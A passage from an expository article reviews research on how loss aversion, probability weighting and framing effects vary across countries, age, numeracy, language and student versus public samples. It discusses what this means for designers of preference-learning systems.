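| Nicaragua | 2.88 | 2.38 |

Poorer countries tend to have a higher λ. When l'Haridon and Vieider related λ to national income per person, they obtained this line for countries otherwise like the United States:

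λ = 1.61 + 0.194 × ln(US income / the country's income)

For a country with a tenth of US income, the logarithm is 2.30, so the predicted λ is 1.61 + 0.45, or about 2.06. Each halving of income adds 0.13 to the predicted λ. L'Haridon and Vieider treated members of the oil group OPEC separately, because oil revenue raises a country's average income without reaching most of its people. As they expected, students there resembled those in poorer countries, with a λ about 0.43 higher than income alone would predict. The link with income held when they controlled for geography, the quality of institutions, the origins of the legal system and genetic diversity.

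National income still predicts λ poorly for some countries. Even if British incomes were only half of American ones, the line would predict a λ of 1.75 for the United Kingdom, more than 1.1 below the estimate. Chile is much poorer than the United States, yet its λ is almost the same. A designer who has data from a country should therefore use them instead of predicting λ from its income.

The estimates also depend on the model. If the model allows the value of money to curve, predicted loss aversion is 1.25 at US income and rises by 0.221 for each log unit that income falls below that. The prediction for a country with a tenth of US income is then 1.76 instead of 2.06. Loss aversion rises by a similar amount in poorer countries under both models, but its level differs between the models by 0.3 or more. A company that took its American figure from one model and its Ethiopian figure from the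 other would mistake this difference between models for a difference between people.

### More loss averse, but more willing to gamble

Students in poorer countries were also more willing to take risks overall, which seems to contradict their higher λ. The difference is clearest in gambles with no possible loss. The table shows the sure sum that an average male student would find as attractive as a chance of winning €20, calculated from the fitted weights.

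| Chance of winning €20 | Average payoff | United States | Nicaragua |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | €2.50 | €3.10 | €6.90 |
| 1 in 2 | €10.00 | €9.10 | €11.50 |
| 7 in 8 | €17.50 | €16.10 | €16.20 |

The American would sell a 50% chance of winning €20 for less than its average payoff of €10, while the Nicaraguan would want more than €10 for it. Loss aversion (λ) doesn't affect these choices because it applies only to losses, so people can strongly dislike losses and still be eager to gamble for gains.

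The two tendencies partly cancel out in a mixed lottery. The person in the earlier example is indifferent to a coin toss that would either win her an item or cost her $100. If probabilities count at face value, the item is worth λ × $100 to her, which is $161 with the American λ and $288 with the Nicaraguan one. But the Nicaraguan students also gave more weight to an even chance of winning and less to an even chance of losing. With those weights included, the figures are $177 and $218, so the gap shrinks from $127 to $41.

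A preference learner that copies λ from this experiment must therefore also copy the probability weights. With λ alone, it would greatly exaggerate how differently average students in the two countries respond to the toss. In this example, a single correction using the whole sample's λ and weights is fairly accurate for the average student. It gives a value of $191 for the item, which is $14 too high for the American and $27 too low for the Nicaraguan. The 1992 figure of 2.25, without weights, would give $225.

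Fear of hunger, which can make a poor household look loss averse, probably does not explain the higher λ in poor countries here, because the students lost only money that the experimenters had given them. Fear of hunger also does not fit the greater willingness of students in poor countries to take risks with gains.

The result is also surprising because most studies within countries find that richer people take more risks, while people in richer countries take fewer. L'Haridon and Vieider mention economic models in which markets shape people's attitudes to risk as a country develops, but they do not settle on a cause.

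Sampling could explain the pattern, because university students in a very poor country may come from unusually rich families. A rich Ethiopian student may take risks that a farmer would avoid. L'Haridon and Vieider therefore compared their Ethiopian students with a representative sample of the country's rural population, who had completed the same type of task. The rural Ethiopians had similar attitudes to risk and were also more risk tolerant than the Western students. This is good evidence against the sampling explanation for Ethiopia, the poorest country in the study. But l'Haridon and Vieider made the comparison in only one of the 30 countries, and they report the similarity for attitudes to risk in general rather than for λ.

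### How much a person's country reveals

Countries can differ on average while people within each country differ even more. L'Haridon and Vieider estimated how much each parameter varied across all the students and how much of that variation was between countries.

| Parameter | Share of the variance that country explains |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to probability | Over 30% |
| Loss aversion (λ) | About the same |
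| Pessimism about gains | 13.3% |
| Optimism about losses | 6.4% |

These shares make country look more informative than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. If country explains 30% of the variance in loss aversion, the standard deviation that remains is √0.7, or about 84%, of the original, so knowing the country reduces the typical error in guessing someone's λ by only about 16%. The reduction is about 7% for pessimism about gains and 3% for optimism about losses.

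The fitted distribution of λ, which has a median of 2 and 94% of its values between 1 and 5, shows how wide the remaining spread is. If country explains 30% of the variance in the logarithm of λ, about two thirds of the students in a country with a median of 2 have a λ between roughly 1.4 and 2.8. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the German and Nicaraguan averages. In the coin toss for the item, if students take the probabilities at face value, a student at the bottom of this range would value the item at $140 and one at the top at $280.

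A correction set by country can therefore remove an error that a whole population shares and still be inaccurate for many of its members. An assistant serving one Peruvian could start from the national figure, but it should be ready to abandon it as it learns about its user.

Adding personal characteristics such as sex, height and field of study hardly improved the predictions. A few national indicators accounted better for the differences between countries: income, inequality, OPEC membership and whether the university was private explained roughly 40% to 70% as much variance as country itself, depending on the parameter. A designer with no data from a country could use such indicators for a first guess. But if country explains 30% of the variance in λ between individuals, the indicators would explain at most about a fifth of the total variance.

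### Culture or national income

Other researchers attribute the differences between countries mainly to culture. In *Risk Preferences Around the World*, Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015) surveyed people in 53 countries about hypothetical lotteries. In every country, participants on average avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses. How strongly they avoided risk depended on economic conditions as well as culture.

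Rieger and his co-authors measured culture with scales that the researcher Geert Hofstede had developed for comparing countries. Individualism means putting one's own interests before those of the group, and power distance means accepting hierarchy. Uncertainty avoidance means preferring fixed rules and predictable situations. Masculinity includes attitudes such as the belief that a career matters more for men than for women. They linked risk attitudes to individualism and uncertainty avoidance.

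The same three researchers made a stronger case for culture in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2020). They reasoned that losses provoke emotions and that culture influences how people handle those emotions. In their data from 53 countries, loss aversion increased with individualism, power distance and masculinity, while uncertainty avoidance mattered less.

According to a blogger's outline of *Mei Wang, Marc Oliver Rieger, and Thorsten Hens, "The Impact of Culture"* (2018), the study measured loss aversion by asking students to imagine an even chance of losing $25 or winning a larger sum. The students stated how large the win had to be before they would accept, then did the same for a loss of $100. The researchers divided each answer by the loss and averaged the two ratios to get λ, their measure of loss aversion. According to the outline, λ averaged 2.0 across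 countries and ranged from about 1 in Luxembourg, Bosnia and Tanzania to 7.5 in Georgia, and economic conditions did not seem to matter.

That average is very close to l'Haridon and Vieider's 1.94, but the two studies' results differ on which populations are the most loss averse. In the 53-country survey, Africans had the lowest loss aversion and Eastern Europeans the highest. In the paid experiment, Nigeria and Ethiopia were well above average, while the Czech Republic had the third-lowest λ of all 30 countries.

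Part of this disagreement could come from the survey's λ, which ignores probability weights. For a fairer comparison, we can use the paid experiment's fitted parameters to calculate how large a win a student would need for each euro at risk. The ratio is 1.77 for American men and between 1.79 and 2.21 for men in the four African countries. Africans are still not the least loss averse by this measure, so probability weighting alone can't explain the conflict. Other possible causes are the different selection of countries and the lack of real stakes in the survey. A designer would weaken the correction for African users if they relied on the survey, but strengthen it if they relied on the experiment.

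L'Haridon and Vieider raise two objections to the survey's method. The survey asked people how much they would pay for a chance to win. Paying can feel like a loss, so their answers may reflect loss aversion even though the lottery offers only gains. The survey used a different kind of question for losses, which makes it hard to compare answers about gains and losses. It also contained too few kinds of lottery to measure probability weighting in detail. When Rieger and his co-authors later fitted prospect theory to the survey data, they had to describe weighting with a single number and assume that it was the same for gains and losses. The data from the paid experiment do not support that restriction.

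The objection about prices is weaker for the questions on loss aversion, which deliberately mix gains and losses. The lack of detail on probability weighting is more serious for these questions, because a student who gives little weight to an even chance of winning would also demand a large prize and so appear loss averse.

L'Haridon and Vieider also tested the cultural explanation and found little support for it. Their student participants rated statements based on Hofstede's scales, such as whether people should sacrifice their own interests for their group. In the supplementary results, individualism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance had no significant relationship with λ. Masculinity had a small relationship with it, in the direction Wang and her co-authors predicted.

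But this test compared students within the same country. The analysis gave every country its own baseline, which absorbs whatever its students have in common, including their national culture. It can therefore show that more individualist Japanese students are no more loss averse than less individualist ones, but not whether Japan's culture makes its students more or less loss averse than American students. The null result counts against a link between personal values and loss aversion, but it leaves open much of the cultural explanation for differences between nations.

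National income has the better support in the paid data, but l'Haridon and Vieider do not list national scores on Hofstede's scales among the additional factors they controlled for. Rich and poor countries also tend to differ in their values, so a comparison of 30 countries may not be able to separate the effects of income and values. For example, in an older comparison of Americans, Germans, Poles and Chinese, Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee proposed that people in collectivist societies take more risks because their families and friends would help them after a loss. L'Haridon and Vieider pointed out that differences in national income would also fit the results.

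In *The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues recently found some support for Weber and Hsee's idea. Collectivist values were associated with more risk-taking, particularly when the wording emphasized losses. They also suggest that prompting people in individualist societies to think in collectivist terms could affect their decisions. If so, a correction based on nationality could miss changes within the same person.

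Ancestry may also help explain the differences between countries. An analysis of a worldwide survey found that willingness to take risks was strongly related to the genetic diversity of a country's population and only weakly to national income. This is the reverse of l'Haridon and Vieider's result. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that a general question about willingness to take risks captures more than how people respond to known odds. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of newer research that combines several surveys from 116 countries, also links attitudes to risk with how distantly populations are related. It reports that countries keep much the same ranking across representative samples, which suggests that the differences don't come only from the design of one questionnaire. However, these surveys concern risk and patience, so they do not show that λ is equally stable.

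Whether income or culture drives loss aversion matters mainly to designers who lack recent measurements of λ and cannot measure it among their own users. If income drives it, λ should fall as a country grows richer, and a figure from 2012 may already be too high for a fast-growing economy. If culture drives it, the figure should stay accurate for longer, and people who emigrate may keep their loss aversion.

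### Choices learned from experience

In all these experiments, participants were told the odds, but people often learn what an option is worth by trying it, as they do with restaurants or videos. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) tested the same people on both kinds of choice. Their 561 participants, about 50 per country and almost all university-educated, came from countries including the United States, Iran, Japan, Morocco and India. The researchers tied the bonus for good choices to the local price of a student lunch.

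In the learning task, participants chose between pairs of abstract symbols and saw after each choice how many points each symbol had won. In some pairs, one symbol won 10 points 75% of the time and the other won 10 points 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same odds but a prize of 1 point. After 120 choices, the researchers rearranged the symbols into new pairs and stopped showing the results.

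One of the new pairs combined the worse of two 10-point symbols, which paid 2.5 points on average, with the better of two 1-point symbols, which paid 0.75. Participants chose the higher-paying symbol only 33% of the time, and less than half the time in every country. They had apparently learned how good each symbol was compared with its original partner instead of how much it paid. Anllo and colleagues call this context-dependent valuation.

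When the same participants saw the prizes and odds written out, they chose the option with the higher average payoff about 60% of the time in the equivalent problem. Their mistake in the learning task therefore didn't come from a general dislike of long odds.

Attitudes to stated odds varied more between countries. Anllo and colleagues summarized them by how much a 10-point prize counted in people's choices. For the median participant in Chile it counted as 2.8 points, and in Israel as 6.2. A 25% chance of 10 points was therefore worth 0.7 points to the Chilean and 1.55 to the Israeli, so only the Israeli would tend to prefer it to a guaranteed 1 point. Differences in national development and cultural distance were only weakly related to these attitudes.

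The corresponding measure for the learning task showed no clear differences between countries. With about 50 people per country, the study could have missed moderate differences, and its test for country differences was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.066). However, a comparison of statistical models favoured the one without country differences. Anllo and colleagues concluded that context-dependent valuation is much more stable across countries than choices from described odds, though they did not consider 11 countries enough to call it universal.

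This distinction matters for recommendation feeds, whose users mostly learn from experience. Suppose a feed shows someone a mediocre film alongside terrible ones, and a good film alongside excellent ones. She may later choose the mediocre film over the good one, and a learner that takes her choices at face value would conclude that she likes it more. A correction for this anomaly might work in many countries with little adjustment. The study provides no evidence that the same is true for λ, because its participants could win points but never lose them.

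## Framing effects across countries, ages and levels of numeracy

A framing effect is easier to measure than λ because it requires only one hypothetical question in two wordings, so researchers have tested framing on much larger international samples. They usually use the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports responses to it from people in 47 countries.

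In the original version, participants imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people. They choose between a programme with a certain result and a risky one. Some read the results described as lives saved, others as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the risky programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 28% |
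| Loss | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

If 400 of the 600 die, 200 live, so the two wordings describe the same outcomes. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors should make the same choice under both. The size of the framing effect in a population is

framing effect = share choosing the risky option under the loss wording − share choosing it under the gain wording

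which for Tversky and Kahneman's participants was 78% − 28%, or 50 percentage points.

Prospect theory attributes the result to a shift in the reference point. The gain wording suggests a starting point where everybody dies, and the loss wording suggests one where everybody lives. With α = 0.88 and unweighted probabilities, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 105.9, against 92.8 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Under the loss wording, 400 certain deaths have a value of −194.9λ and the gamble has a value of −185.6λ, so the gamble is now better. Because λ multiplies both values, it doesn't affect which programme is better, so a country's λ can't be used to predict whether its people will switch.

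### Framing and general willingness to take risks

Two populations can respond equally to wording and still differ in how much risk they take. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) found this in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, which compared 648 college students with 259 certified public accountants. Each person answered one problem worded as gains and one worded as losses. One problem was about a disease and the other about business, to hide the connection between them.

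| | Risky choices, gain wording | Risky choices, loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Accountants | 42% | 78% | 36 points |

Suppose an insurance app always describes what customers could lose. It would record 65% of the students and 78% of the accountants taking the risk, but each figure combines general willingness to take risks with the effect of the wording. Suppose the learner also knows that 30% of the students take the risk under the gain wording. If it assumes the same percentage for accountants, it infers a framing effect of 48 points for them, which is a third too large. If it assumes instead that framing affects both groups equally, it infers that 43% of accountants would take the risk under the gain wording, which is nearly right. The loss-worded choices alone give no reason to prefer either assumption. To separate willingness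 to take risks from the effect of the wording, the app has to show some customers the gain wording.

A framing effect can also occur without the majority changing sides. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the example of an experiment in which 67% take the risk under the gain wording and 90% under the loss wording. Most people gamble under both wordings because this population likes risk, but the share is 23 points higher under the loss wording. A researcher who looks only for a reversed majority would wrongly report that framing had no effect.

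### The disease problem in 47 countries

Before the pandemic, the main international test was the Many Labs project, which repeated the disease problem with 6,344 people in 36 samples from ten countries. It found a framing effect of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is roughly what results when the share of risky choices rises from 37% to 63%. The 1981 effect was about 1.2. Many Labs found no clear differences between countries, but over 70% of its participants were American, so it could easily have missed them.

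Rachev and colleagues had a far more varied sample. Between the end of March and the end of May 2020, 88,181 people answered the problem in an online survey that volunteers had translated into 47 languages and dialects. The question now named the participant's own country. The framing effect was d = 0.69, equivalent to a rise from 35% to 65%. The effect was also larger among their American participants than among those in Many Labs (0.75 against 0.63).

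The researchers had predicted a larger effect, on the theory that anxiety makes people more sensitive to context. People who were more stressed or more worried about the virus did show slightly stronger framing effects, but both associations were less than a tenth as large as the effect of the wording itself. The pandemic may also have enlarged the effect by making a question about a deadly disease less abstract.

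Countries differed by more than chance in both their overall share of risky choices and the size of the framing effect. These differences are hard to interpret, because people joined the survey through social media and the national samples ranged from 97 in Russia to 18,444 in Finland. Nearly three quarters of the participants were women, and their share ranged from 44% in Japan to 88% in New Zealand. Sex can't explain much of the variation, since the framing effect was almost the same for women (0.72) and men (0.68), but education and other differences between the samples might.

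People in richer countries chose the sure programme more often, which fits l'Haridon and Vieider's finding that students in richer countries take fewer risks with money. The framing effect had no statistically significant relationship with national income, though the estimated effect was larger in richer countries (p = 0.08). People in countries with higher COVID-19 death tolls were also more cautious, but no more sensitive to the wording. A designer could therefore use income for a first guess at a country's general caution, but has little basis for using it to set a framing correction.

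Zhang and colleagues analysed answers to the disease problem from up to 54 countries and regions. They found that the framing effect was largest where culture was neither strongly individualist nor strongly collectivist, and smaller towards both ends. This inverted U appeared with each of three indices of culture, but the indices measure closely related things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. If the pattern is real, a correction for framing that rises or falls steadily with individualism would be wrong at one end of the scale.

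Familiarity with the problem could also make samples look different. Participants in the pandemic survey who recognised the problem showed a weaker framing effect, but *Online panels in social science research* found no such difference among Americans from two online platforms, although about a quarter of the workers on one platform, Mechanical Turk, had seen the problem before. The framing effects in its four groups ranged from 23 to 33 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. A ten-point gap between two countries may therefore be weak evidence of a real difference unless both samples are large.

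### What the wording leaves out

Changes to the task can alter the framing effect as much as a change of country. In Kühberger's review, the effect averages about d = 0.60 for problems like the original, but ranges from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on features of the experiment. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies, 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points. A later experiment varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts and the probabilities. The effect averaged about 26 points and persisted across nearly all these variations.

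The framing effect disappears, however, when the sure option is fully described. In the usual version, participants read that the sure programme saves 200 people and have to infer what happens to the other 400, but they read both possible results of the risky programme. When the political scientist James Druckman described the sure option as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the effect vanished. Kühberger reports that it also vanishes when researchers leave out part of the risky option's description, such as the two-thirds chance that nobody survives. Other additions and deletions can even reverse it.

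Prospect theory has trouble explaining this, because the missing words don't change the numbers. One explanation is that "200 people will be saved" sounds purely good and "400 people will die" purely bad, whereas the full description is mixed. Another is fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the options to their gist. Under the gain wording, they compare saving some people with saving either some or none, so they prefer the sure programme. Under the loss wording, they compare some deaths with either some or none, so they prefer the gamble. Deleting the part about nobody surviving removes the contrast that the gain comparison depends on.

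Participants might also read "200" as "at least 200", in which case the two wordings would not be equivalent. Reyna and colleagues tried to exclude this reading by telling everyone that the numbers were exact and that $10 for certain could not mean $9 or $11. The effects of 35 and 36 points appeared anyway, so a misunderstanding about quantities is unlikely to be the main cause.

Whether a learner should correct for framing depends partly on what the wording communicates. Speakers tend to describe a result by the property that exceeded their expectations. Someone who says a programme will save 200 people suggests that this is better than expected, so a listener who then favours the programme is using a reasonable clue. Kühberger concludes that framing effects reflect how people communicate rather than simple irrationality. On that view, a system that removes all influence of wording may discard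 a sensible inference along with the bias. The argument is weaker when a computer picks the wording at random, because the wording then gives no clue about expectations.

An estimate of the framing effect from the disease problem may not apply to ordinary product descriptions. Attribute framing changes how a single quality is described and involves no risk, as when a shop labels beef 80% lean or 20% fat. A meta-analysis of 25 food studies, cited by Kühberger, found a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05). A correction that suits ratings could therefore be far too strong for data on what the same customers plan to buy.

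### Numeracy and reflection

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Highly numerate people can easily work out that 400 deaths among 600 people means 200 survivors, so the wording might affect them less. Ellen Peters and colleagues reported such a result for attribute framing in 2006. Participants rated students' exam performance from scores such as 74% correct or the equivalent 26% incorrect. The ratings of less numerate participants differed more between the two versions.

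Zhu and Feldman repeated this experiment and three others from the same article with 860 American online workers. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began, so the researchers could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. More numerate people again showed a weaker framing effect, but the relationship was tiny, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

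Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, called the replication as a whole broadly successful, while FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a mixed outcome. The disagreement comes from the result on frequencies and percentages, such as 5 out of 100 and 5%, not from the result on framing. When Zhu and Feldman divided people into high- and low-numeracy groups, numeracy did not clearly alter the difference between responses to the two formats.

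In risky choices such as the disease problem, numeracy seems to matter even less. In Reyna and colleagues' study, the wording changed the accountants' choices as much as the students', even though the accountants had passed licensing exams that test calculation, had learned expected utility theory and had practised for 11 years on average. They were no better at resisting framing in the business problem.

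Participants who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test were not consistently less affected by framing either. The test consists of three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) The framing effect was 19 points among students who solved none of the puzzles and 44 points among those who solved all three. The accountants showed no steady trend. Their effect was smallest, at 25 points, in the group that solved all three puzzles and largest, at 56 points, in the group that solved two.

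This is strong evidence that mathematical training doesn't remove framing effects, though neither group represents adults who struggle with everyday arithmetic. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, noted that earlier studies of thinking styles had mostly found small effects and that several had weak designs. A system that used a maths test to decide how strongly to correct each user for framing would gain very little accuracy. Numeracy may still be related to loss aversion, which the disease problem doesn't measure.

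### Older adults

The evidence on age comes mainly from a meta-analysis by Ryan Best and Neil Charness (2015), which combined 18 studies with more than 3,000 participants. Under the gain wording, younger adults were somewhat more willing than older adults to take the risk, particularly when the stakes were small sums of money or large numbers of lives. Under the loss wording, age made no difference. Kühberger judges that any differences are small.

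By the definition above, this pattern implies a slightly larger framing effect in older people. For example, if 40% of younger adults and 35% of older adults take the risk under the gain wording, and 60% of both groups take it under the loss wording, the effects are 20 and 25 percentage points. A learner trained only on gain-worded choices would infer that older adults are more cautious in general, while one trained only on loss-worded choices would find no difference between the groups.

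Such comparisons between age groups can't show whether people change as they grow older or whether earlier generations always chose this way. The evidence from children does suggest a real change with age. According to Reyna and colleagues, framing effects emerge as children's numerical skill grows, which is another reason to doubt that the effects result from poor arithmetic.

### Choosing in a foreign language

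Many people who rate AI outputs do so in a second language, which may make their answers depend less on wording. In 2012, Boaz Keysar and colleagues gave people the disease problem in either their native language or a foreign one. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes the result, a smaller framing effect in the foreign language. Keysar and colleagues suggested that people decide less emotionally in a language they learned later.

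A later meta-analysis by Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) also found that language has some influence on decisions. In studies of moral dilemmas, the effect didn't depend on how well participants knew the foreign language, but it did depend on how similar that language was to their own. These results don't establish that the same is true of framing, but if it is, a test of English proficiency would not identify the raters least affected by wording.

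The foreign language effect does not extend to every bias. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) ran six experiments on outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, and on the error of judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype. They found no evidence that using a foreign language reduced either error, even when they made the scenarios emotional. They concluded that language may affect only biases caused by emotion.

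The emotional explanation is not secure enough to make that conclusion a useful rule for designers. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* reviews experiments in which people were sometimes less aroused in a foreign language, but the drop in arousal did not predict the change in their decisions. One study of moral dilemmas did find the expected link. Without a settled cause, designers will find it hard to tell in advance which corrections to weaken for people working in a second language. Meta-analytic evidence supports an effect on decisions in general, but it doesn't show how much framing effects shrink.

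This creates a problem for corrections based on country. Most participants in the 47-country survey could answer in their own language, whereas someone in the same country may rate chatbot answers in English. Suppose the framing effect in one country is 30 points in the local language and 15 in English. A company that took its correction from the survey would remove twice as much as it should. It would do better to test its own raters in the language they work in, using both wordings of each question.

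### Whether framing works or how strongly

There is much better evidence that the framing effect varies in strength across populations than that it exists in some and not in others. In data from 47 countries, Rachev and colleagues' test for national differences in the effect produced a statistic of 314.5, where chance alone would produce about 46. Given the sizes of the national samples, this implies a standard deviation between countries of roughly 0.24, around a mean effect of 1.24, both on the log-odds scale that their analysis used.

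If the national effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.77 and 1.71. For a country where people take the risk half the time overall, those limits correspond to framing effects of about 19 and 40 percentage points. Zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so a country with no framing effect would be very unusual. The true spread between whole populations could be larger or smaller, because the volunteers in different countries may have differed in education and other ways.

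When a particular group appears immune to framing, there is often another explanation. *Education and Decision-Making*, an experiment with Chinese university students, found no framing effect on one problem and a strong one on another. It attributed the first result partly to the students' mathematical training. But that training should have protected them on the second problem too, so the difference must be partly due to the questions. Small samples can also hide a real effect, and may have done so in parts of the 19-country replication of prospect theory.

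Individuals within a population can respond differently to the same change in wording. Of Reyna and colleagues' accountants, 49% chose the same type of option under both wordings, 44% switched in the direction that framing predicts, and 8% switched the other way. The population's framing effect of 36 points is the difference between the percentages who switched in each direction. Some of them may have switched because the two problems had different subjects, or by chance. Still, adjusting every accountant's answers by the average effect would distort the inferred preferences of those whom the wording had not affected.

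## Differences within a country: students, cognitive ability, age and wealth

Most experiments on loss aversion, including the comparison of 30 countries, have used university students. A correction based on students' answers works for the rest of a country only if everyone else weighs losses the same way, but students in the United States weigh losses differently from other Americans.

### Students and the general public

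Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults selected by the polling company YouGov to mirror the national population. One question offered them an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses $1 on average and should appeal only to loss-tolerant people, yet 60% accepted it. Only 28% accepted it among 437 University of Pittsburgh students who took almost the same online survey. The stakes were real, since one randomly chosen part of the survey determined each person's payment, which averaged about $10 in both groups.

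Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 economists to predict these results. On average, the economists expected 31% of the students and 30% of the public to accept the bet. They were nearly right about the students, but twice as many of the public accepted as they had predicted. Only 10% of the economists said they would take the bet themselves. Designers who choose a λ that seems reasonable to them and their colleagues could easily make the same mistake.

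The public was more cautious than the students when there was nothing to lose. Given a choice between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of winning $15 or nothing, 39% of the public took the gamble, compared with 49% of the students. Because the public was less cautious than the students when a loss was possible, a learner with a single setting for willingness to take risks could fit one of these differences but not both.

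Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for each participant using a series of 20 bets that adapted to the person's earlier answers, and a shorter series of 10. They also had results from the shorter series for 2,000 other members of the public, surveyed in 2015, and 369 other students. The table shows how many people in each group were loss tolerant (λ below 1).

| Series of bets | General public | Students |
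|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 57% | 32% |
| 10 questions, same surveys | 47% | 22% |
| 10 questions, earlier surveys | 55% | 16% |

By this measure, about half of Americans are loss tolerant. The average across 11 earlier studies, most of them in laboratories, was 33%. The result doesn't depend on the formula for λ, because the choices themselves show it. Chapman and colleagues report in their *Online Appendix for “Looming Large or Seeming Small?”* that 64% of the public accepted at least one money-losing bet in the longer series, compared with 35% of the students.

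These estimates cast doubt on a standard correction for loss aversion, which assumes a λ of 2.25. A third of Americans had a λ below 0.57 and another third had one above 1.23. In the earlier example of a coin toss for an item, assuming 2.25 was better than assuming 1 only for people with a λ above 1.625, and fewer than a third of Americans have one that high.

Participants received $15 before the longer series to cover any losses. People may gamble more freely with money they have just received, so this could have raised acceptance in both groups, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, because the students received the same sum. Chapman and colleagues also tried a model in which participants add the $15 to every outcome and so see no losses. It predicted 59% of the public's choices correctly, compared with 74% for the model that treats $0 as the reference point.

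Inattention explains little either. Excluding everyone who failed an attention check lowered the loss-tolerant share of the public from 57% to 53%. With two more traditional ways of asking, the share was 54% and 42% for the public, and 35% and 23% for the students. The share therefore depends on the method, but the gap between the two groups was 19 points both times. A designer can be more confident in the direction of the difference, with students more loss averse than the American public, than in the exact λ of either group.

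The gap probably has more to do with age and education than with anything specific to Pittsburgh. Among the 138 members of the public who were under 35 and college-educated, 31% were loss tolerant, almost the same share as among the students. This matters for any company that tests a product on its own young, college-educated staff before releasing it to everyone.

A person's λ is only moderately stable. When Chapman and colleagues repeated the short series after about six months, the two estimates correlated at 0.38, about the same as for their measure of risk aversion. Of the people who were loss tolerant the first time, 71% were loss tolerant again, compared with the roughly half expected if the two results were unrelated.

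The estimates also correlate with some behavior outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently, and those with at least $1,000 in financial assets kept more of their money in shares. Loss-tolerant people also owned fewer financial assets and were more likely to have had a recent financial shock, such as losing a job or needing a major car repair. The correlations are small, and Chapman and colleagues could not tell whether loss tolerance leads to losses or repeated losses make people less sensitive to them. Still, the correlations suggest that a learner could mistake loss tolerance for a taste for gambling when it uses real betting records, as well as when it uses experiments.

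### Earlier estimates for whole populations

Other surveys of the general public have produced higher estimates of loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues discuss a 2011 survey by Hans-Martin von Gaudecker and colleagues, which found a median λ of 2.38. None of its 56 lotteries lost money on average. Lotteries that lose money on average are needed to detect loss tolerance, because people with a λ of 0.6, 0.9 or 1 should all accept any bet that gains money on average. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and the median in that study ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 as the assumptions changed.

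In the United Kingdom, Blake and colleagues (2021) estimated a λ between 1.21 and 2.41 for the population as a whole. Loss tolerance could still be widespread, because many people can have a λ below 1 even when the estimate for the whole population is above 1.

Two Dutch surveys produced individual estimates of λ for fewer than 30% of their participants. The method could not produce estimates for the rest because they had at least once chosen an option that was plainly worse than the alternative. If people who make these mistakes tend to be loss tolerant, leaving them out makes the population look more loss averse than it is.

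Delavande and colleagues (2023), whose survey is the most comparable to the American ones, classified 43% of a representative sample as loss tolerant. That is lower than most of the figures for the American public but well above those for the Pittsburgh students. Loss tolerance was therefore common in the surveys that measured it in individuals, though its prevalence varied.

### Cognitive ability

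Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more strongly related to cognitive ability than to any other personal characteristic they examined. They measured cognitive ability with nine puzzles, six from an intelligence test and three from the cognitive reflection test. People who solved more puzzles tended to have a higher λ. The correlation was 0.20, or 0.17 after controlling for income, education, age, sex and marital status.

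| Bets that mix a gain and a loss | Lowest third in ability accepted | Highest third in ability accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gains money on average | 74% | 65% |
| Loses money on average | 60% | 35% |

Both groups often passed up the option with the higher average payoff. The lowest third did so mainly by accepting bad bets, and the highest third also refused many good ones. Over all 20 questions, the highest third took the better option 66% of the time and the lowest third 56%. A designer may need to correct more for loss aversion in able people, even if they need less correction in general.

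In *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2020) also found more loss aversion among people with higher cognitive skills, in a different American sample. They tested 845 people for 17 biases in 2014 and again in 2017. To measure loss aversion, they offered two hypothetical bets, one simple and one compound, that risked a small loss but gained money on average, and recorded which ones people refused. Loss aversion correlated positively with each of four tests of cognitive skill, with an average correlation of 0.25 after they corrected for measurement error. Most of the other biases were less common among people with high scores, so someone with a high score would need a stronger correction for loss aversion but a weaker one for, say, overconfidence.

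Some of these correlations could be artifacts of careless answers. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) gave a large group of Danes several tasks. Random answers would make people look more cautious in some tasks and less cautious in others. The correlation between ability and risk aversion was negative in some tasks and positive in others. They concluded that people of lower ability make more random choices but do not necessarily have a different attitude to risk. Chapman and colleagues add that the Danish data show no relationship between ability and loss aversion.

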